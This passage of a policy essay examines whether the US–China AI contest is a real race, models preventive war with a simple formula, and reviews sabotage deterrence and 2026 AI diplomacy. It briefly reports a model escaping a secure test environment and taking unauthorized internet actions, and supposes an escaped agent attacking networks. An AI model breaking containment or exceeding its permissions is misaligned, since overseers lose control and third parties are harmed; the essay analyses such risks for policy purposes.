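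Even a large lead would not be a victory in itself. *'Winning' AI Arms Races* asks advocates of racing what America would do if it reached AGI a year or two before China, and whether it would stand by while China caught up. Arbel and Tokson think a lasting victory would require conquering the other country, permanently disabling its AI research or threatening it into submission. The Asia Society notes that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years, and that the United States did not use that time to stop the Soviet bomb. The race framing therefore makes most sense to someone who expects AI to improve itself very quickly and the leader to act on its advantage before losing it.

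### Who gains from the story

Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the race to superintelligence began largely as a Western fiction. In a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, he describes the narrative as "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He disputes the claim that China is racing to build superintelligence and turn it into lasting geopolitical dominance, but he doesn't deny the ordinary commercial and military competition.

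Transformer tells how that story reached Washington. Its account draws on a paper that its reporter wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, so the two are not independent. The account begins in 2017, when China announced its aim to lead the world in AI by 2030. The same year, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "Manhattan Project" for AGI and said his company, OpenAI, would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind China. The defense contractors Palantir and Scale AI used the same rivalry to argue for more military spending on AI, and both won large Pentagon contracts.

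Schmidt was closer to policy than most. His National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence called in 2021 for a fivefold rise in Pentagon AI spending and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission, later joined the White House and was among the officials behind the chip controls of October 2022. Transformer also names Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project among the groups that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking. Two other groups on that list, the RAND Corporation and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks. Transformer discloses that the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is its own main funder.

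Under Trump, companies and investors used the race story to advance a different agenda. They cited China in campaigns against state AI laws, and OpenAI mentioned China more than thirty times in its recommendations for the administration's AI Action Plan.

The lobbyists' interests are a good reason to discount what they say about China, but they can still be right. Chinese companies did come within a few months of the best American models, much as the lobbyists had warned. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls and Nvidia wants looser ones, yet both say their policy would help America win. This disagreement makes it unlikely that they invented the race together, but it also suggests that we can learn little about China from the word "race".

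Race talk is not only American. Edelman told Brookings that the idea of a race is more of an after-the-fact justification for policy in the United States and "more baked into the dynamic in China". He gave little evidence for this, but it needn't contradict Ó hÉigeartaigh, because Beijing may well see a race for technological and economic leadership without seeing one to superintelligence. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, treats the contest between the superpowers as real and barely controlled.

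### A belief that makes itself true

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, is more interested in how people use the race to argue against safety rules than in whether it is real. They argue that a government should put off regulating AI until it has secured the lead, because every month of extra speed adds more to national security than oversight would. Abiri calls this argument the Regulation Sacrifice and says it makes sense only if three things are true.

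The AI competition is a race only if speed produces a lasting lead, and Abiri thinks it doesn't. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which model gives the better answer, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. The lead shrank even though the United States had about ten times as much computing infrastructure as China over this period and attracted more than eleven times as much private AI investment in 2024.

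The race argument also depends on rules slowing developers down enough to matter. Abiri replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can attract investment, and that environmental standards did not destroy the car industry. This is the less convincing part of his case, since a rule that makes a company finish its safety tests before release is meant to slow the company down.

Finally, being first must add more to security than hasty deployment takes away. Abiri expects weak oversight to help propagandists and hackers soon, to spread the knowledge needed for biological weapons somewhat later, and eventually to leave governments deploying AGI they can't control. A short lead would be worth these risks only if it brought a decisive benefit, which he concedes is possible in principle.

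The deregulation becomes mutual because each government uses the other to justify it. Trump revoked Biden's AI safety order, calling it a threat to American leadership. China's 2023 rules for generative AI kept strict censorship but dropped the draft's blanket licensing requirement. Abiri admits that Beijing's motives are hard to establish. He also says that the only binding commitment in the international Bletchley Declaration of 2023 was to meet again.

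Abiri shows that racing is a poor excuse for having no rules, but he doesn't solve the problem of a rival that won't adopt them. American law can't stop a Chinese company from publishing a dangerous open-weight model. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that a comfortable American lead would help safety, because the leader could use part of it for careful work. Rendall and colleagues answer that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would do what people intend. According to Arbel and Tokson, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment. A government that thinks this way is unlikely to give up any of its lead for safety. Katzke and Futerman (2024) add in *The Manhattan Trap* that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, racing for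 it also raises the risk of a great-power war.

Calling the competition a race may also make it one. If Washington speeds up because it thinks Beijing is racing, Beijing sees a threat and speeds up too, which seems to prove Washington right. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma, in which each state's attempts to protect itself alarm the other and leave both less safe.

Chips provide some evidence of this. Nvidia had at least 90 percent of China's AI chip market before 2023, but by 2025 domestic chips made up nearly 41 percent. Chan thinks American restrictions pushed China to build its own industry faster, though China had already set out in 2014 to become a leader in semiconductors by 2030. Transformer also recounts that Samm Sacks, an American researcher, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House released its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a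 race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

Gao Zhikai, vice president of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, makes a similar charge against Allison's theory. In an interview published by the Chinese news site ifeng in November 2026, Gao said that *Destined for War* had persuaded much of the American government, military and intelligence services that war with China is inevitable. That belief can easily lead to the view that it is better to fight early, while America is still stronger. Gao considers the theory wrong for two nuclear powers because the wars Allison studied were conventional.

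Allison answers that naming the danger helps leaders avoid it, and he says he wrote the book for that purpose. Gao names no official who drew the conclusion he fears, and Allison himself advises leaders to practice restraint and keep talking. Still, a reader could easily remember Allison's warning that war might be more likely than not and forget his advice. The Chinese title Gao uses for the book, which roughly means "there is bound to be a war", doesn't help. Gao himself argues that to keep the peace, China must have an invincible army and make sure Americans know it. Many people in Washington would take that as a reason to spend more on weapons.

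### How to tell a real race from an imagined one

Some signs of an all-out race are missing. Rendall and colleagues don't see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and Washington has loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. Chinese companies let anyone download many of their best models, which Beijing would be unlikely to permit if it thought those models might soon give one country global dominance. Releasing them makes sense for a country that wants foreign users and is short of compute. The case for a real race would be much stronger if Beijing began pooling the country's chips, stopped companies from publishing their models and told them to put AGI ahead of applications. How Chinese companies use the compute they can get is better evidence than total spending, especially how much goes to training larger models and automating research rather than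 serving customers.

The most informative test would be how one country reacts when the other slows down. If China is mainly pursuing its own economic goals, an American slowdown should make little difference to its plans. If it is racing out of fear, it should slow down too, at least once it trusts that the American slowdown is real. If it wants to dominate, it should keep going and try to take the lead. Model scores alone would be a poor guide, because Chinese developers learn from American releases and might progress more slowly just because they had less to copy. Their chip orders, hiring and training budgets would be better evidence of their intentions.

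## Whether the AI contest makes war between the United States and China more likely

A government that fears falling behind in AI can speed up its own work, but under some conditions it also has a reason to go to war. The political scientist James Fearon explained why in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys lives and wealth, so there is nearly always a peaceful deal that both sides would prefer to fighting. Fearon gave several reasons governments sometimes fail to reach one. Each side knows its own strength better than its rival does and has reason to exaggerate it, so both may expect to win. Another reason is the commitment problem. A state that expects to become much stronger can't credibly promise to show restraint later, because nothing will stop it from breaking the promise once it has the power to do so. Its rival may then prefer to fight while its own chances are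 still good.

### How a sudden shift in power can start a war

Suppose two states divide something worth 1 in every period, such as influence over a region, and the winner of a war takes all of it from then on. One state is declining, so it would win a war now with probability p but from the next period onward with a lower probability q. War lowers its payoff by c, and d (between 0 and 1) is the weight it gives to the future. Both c and the payoffs are averages per period.

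If the declining state fights now, it can expect p − c. If it waits, the best offer it can hope for today is the whole stake, which adds 1 − d to its average. After the shift, the rising state will offer no more than the declining state could get by fighting at that point. That is q − c, or zero if fighting would be worse than giving in. The declining state therefore fights now if

p − c > (1 − d) + d × max(0, q − c)

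With the illustrative values p = 0.7, q = 0.4, d = 0.9 and c = 0.2, fighting is worth 0.5 to the declining state and waiting is worth 0.28, so it attacks. If the war also costs the rising state 0.2, the rising state gets only 0.1 from fighting. A permanent 55–45 split in the declining state's favor would leave both better off than war. The rising state would promise that split today, but after the shift it would have no reason to offer more than 0.2.

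The risk of war depends heavily on the size and speed of the shift. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 0.65, waiting would be worth 0.505, slightly more than fighting, and peace would hold. China's economic growth has changed the balance gradually, which gives both governments time to adjust. AI might change it within months if AI systems start doing most AI research. Even then, a country would need time to turn better AI into military power, because it would have to buy, build and deploy weapons.

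In this model, the declining state could be either Allison's ruling power, the United States, or his rising power, China. As long as American companies have the best models and most of the computing power, China has more reason to fear a sudden shift against it. If Chinese companies were about to pull ahead, the United States would have a reason to act first. AI could therefore give either country a motive for preventive war, and the country with that motive could change from year to year.

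### Do nuclear weapons make the trap obsolete?

Gao Zhikai argues against Allison that past conventional wars are no guide to conflict between two nuclear powers. Allison's own cases support this, since those after 1945 did not end in war. The model does too. If c rises to 0.8 and nothing else changes, fighting is worth −0.1 and waiting 0.1, so the declining state keeps the peace. The two options are worth the same when c is 0.6. A full nuclear exchange would do either country far more harm than any gain could offset, so c could be well above 1. Gao seems right that neither government would deliberately start such a war to stop a gradual decline.

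But leaders may think they can fight a war without it going nuclear. Suppose a conventional war brings a loss of 0.2 and a nuclear one a loss of 5. A leader who sees a 10 percent chance of escalation faces an expected loss of 0.68 and waits. If the leader thinks the chance is 5 percent, the expected loss falls to 0.44, and fighting is worth more (0.26) than waiting (0.1). In this example, AI could make war more attractive without abolishing nuclear deterrence, just by leading one government to believe that escalation was somewhat less likely.

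AI might make war more likely by making nuclear forces easier to destroy. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who worry that it could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or create an impenetrable missile defense. Fearon doubts this, arguing that countermeasures would defeat such efforts even if a superintelligence directed them. Other skeptics think spies would soon wipe out any advantage, and AI might also help countries hide and protect their weapons. Fearon's view seems more likely to be right for now, because an attacker would have to find almost every weapon to prevent the few survivors from serving as a deterrent. Still, a government that wrongly believes it is about to lose its deterrent could be quick to launch in a crisis.

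The formula also assumes that a state that gives in loses only the stake. Leaders who expected a rival with a decisive strategic advantage to overthrow them would expect to lose more. With c at 0.8, an extra loss from giving in of just over 0.22 per period would make fighting the better choice again. With c at 5, the extra loss would have to be about 4.9, so leaders would have to fear domination almost as much as nuclear war. Some people do think this way. "Better dead than Red" was a Cold War slogan, and the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis rather than let the Soviet Union keep missiles in Cuba.

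### The three risks of a race

The title of Rendall and colleagues' paper refers to a "triple risk": losing the race, provoking a war and losing control of AI. The United States could lose a race that it pushed China into, since at most one country can win. Earlier arms races also carried a risk of war. Loss of control is new, since nobody worried that nuclear weapons would pursue their own goals.

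Several of the paper's routes to war don't require anyone to plan one. Automated weapons leave leaders less time to think, and a government might eventually automate the decision to launch nuclear missiles. Several nuclear powers have given assurances against this, but the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent, and a weaker state that is losing ground might find automation attractive. Existing tests measure AI capabilities poorly, so two governments could look at the same evidence and both expect to win, which is the other cause of war that Fearon identified. One might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already hacked its systems.

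Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful about preventive war. They think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, that an attack might fail to stop a rival's program, and that neither country would readily attack a nuclear power for doing something that looks harmless. They make an exception for a rival whose AI was visibly improving itself at great speed. Their point about science fiction is probably the weakest, since the American and Chinese presidents now discuss AI risks with each other. (Trump's use of the term "super intelligence" is poor evidence of what he expects, because he uses it for AI in general.)

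Taiwan is the most likely place for these pressures to matter. It makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and its disputed status could lead to war even without the AI contest. A conflict would probably halt chip production, which would hurt American AI companies more than Chinese ones because the Americans buy far more of the best chips. A Chinese government that expected to lose the AI contest might therefore see some benefit in a disruption that hurt both countries. Beijing's claim to Taiwan is much older than the AI boom, so AI would be an additional motive at most, but it could affect the timing of a conflict.

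The risk of losing control comes from the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. A race leaves less time to solve it, takes money and people away from safety research, and encourages secrecy. The least careful developer could decide the outcome for everyone, and Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 artificial general intelligence projects in 37 countries. In a 2023 survey, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043.

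The risk of losing control of a superintelligence could make war less likely or more likely. It makes a superintelligence less valuable, which weakens the case for racing to build one. But it also gives a government another reason to attack if it thinks its rival is about to lose control of one.

AI could also make peace easier to keep. Rendall and colleagues note that it might help monitor arms control agreements and even let countries make binding commitments. Such commitments would address Fearon's problem directly, though it is hard to see how a state could bind itself with software it could later switch off.

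### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the defense contractor Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction. No country would try to dominate the world through superintelligence, because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, if those failed, with strikes on data centers. The proposal is an attempt to supply the AI equivalent of MAD that Allison and Schmidt could not identify in 2020. In the model's terms, the threat of sabotage would keep q from collapsing, so no country would need to go to war to protect it.

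The main criticism is that the threat of sabotage may not be credible. Nobody knows whether cyberattacks would stop a determined country for long, and bombing data centers in a country with nuclear weapons could start the war the policy is supposed to prevent. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney responded to the policy in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

Sabotage also has to come earlier than nuclear retaliation. Under MAD, a country responds to an attack it can see. To stop a rival's superintelligence, it must act before the system exists, relying on what its spies think is in the rival's laboratories. Waiting for certainty may leave it too late to act, but acting on wrong intelligence would mean attacking a nuclear power for nothing. Limited, deniable sabotage might still delay a rival, as the Stuxnet computer worm delayed Iran by damaging its centrifuges, but Iran had no nuclear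 weapons with which to threaten a response.

### What the two governments did in 2026

Xi Jinping brought up the Thucydides Trap in all three cities where he met Trump in 2026. He did so in Beijing in May, and in Washington in September he said, "The Thucydides Trap can be overcome." In *How US and China can nimbly escape the Thucydides Trap*, Wang (2026) considers this perhaps the most consequential line of the Washington visit. In Shenzhen in November, at a summit with Trump and Vladimir Putin, Xi said that the three countries should try to avoid the trap.

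Xi's version puts much of the burden on Washington. According to Xinhua's *Xi makes four points on how major countries should get along* (2026), he asked the three countries to respect one another's core interests and not to challenge one another's red lines, which for China include Taiwan. Allison also wants the ruling power to make some accommodation, but he warns about arrogance in the rising power too. In the same speech, Xi called for the eventual destruction of all nuclear weapons. If Gao is right that these weapons make the trap obsolete, eliminating them would bring it back unless something else deterred war.

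Talks on AI moved slowly. In May the two presidents agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on it, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that officials held the first one in September, as part of wider trade talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system at that month's meetings for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents, but Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) notes that the discussion left out American controls on chip exports.

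The Washington summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Late that night, the White House announced a continuing dialogue, due to meet by November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed that China had agreed to both. The summit set no limits on what either country could build.

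Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, observes that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel. A possible example came that same week, when OpenAI said it had paused training of its most capable models after one broke out of a secure test environment and took unauthorized actions on the internet. Prescott (2026), in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, contrasts such incidents with the summit's state dinner and suggests that the hotline may amount to Bessent and a Chinese vice premier phoning each other. Trump said after the meetings that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed.

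In a speech on November 10, Bessent said the governments expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. When Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, and they agreed to draft an action plan for "strategic stability". A Chinese account, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no new AI agreement. The next day, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed new American curbs on AI chips among the threats to the improvement in relations.

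A working hotline would be worth having. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese networks, a quick call could keep Beijing from mistaking the accident for an act of war. But a hotline would only help with misunderstandings, and it would not reassure a government that correctly believed the balance of power was about to shift against it. Chip controls affect that balance far more than a hotline does, and Washington kept them out of the talks on the alert system.

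### Arms control or parallel measures

Many American opponents of an AI treaty fear that courts, journalists and shareholders would hold American companies to its terms while Chinese laboratories carried on in secret. This worry has some precedent. In 2015 Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would support hacking to steal commercial secrets, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. AI work is also hard to inspect, as Kissinger and Allison acknowledged in their 2023 article on arms control. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so even thorough inspection of large data centers might work only for a time.

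In Fearon's terms, secret cheating could produce the sudden shift in power that a treaty was meant to prevent. This is a good argument against an agreement that relies on trust, but a weaker one against a narrow agreement that both sides can check. Without a treaty, China could openly do whatever it might have done by cheating. The risk to the United States in signing is the progress its companies would give up, and it could keep that loss small by starting with modest limits.

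Parallel national measures avoid much of the problem, since each country adopts them for its own benefit and doesn't depend on the other to comply. Prescott thinks even an understanding of this kind could reduce the risk. Rendall and colleagues add that safety research by one country can help everyone, because no government gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The United States could share AI alignment methods for the same reason, though some might also help a rival build more useful systems.

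Parallel measures are limited because each government will adopt only what it would want anyway. Neither government is likely to slow its best AI companies by itself while it fears being overtaken, so these measures do more to prevent accidents than to solve the commitment problem. They suit nuclear command particularly well, because a country that secretly let software decide whether to use nuclear weapons would endanger itself as well as its rival. Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over that decision.
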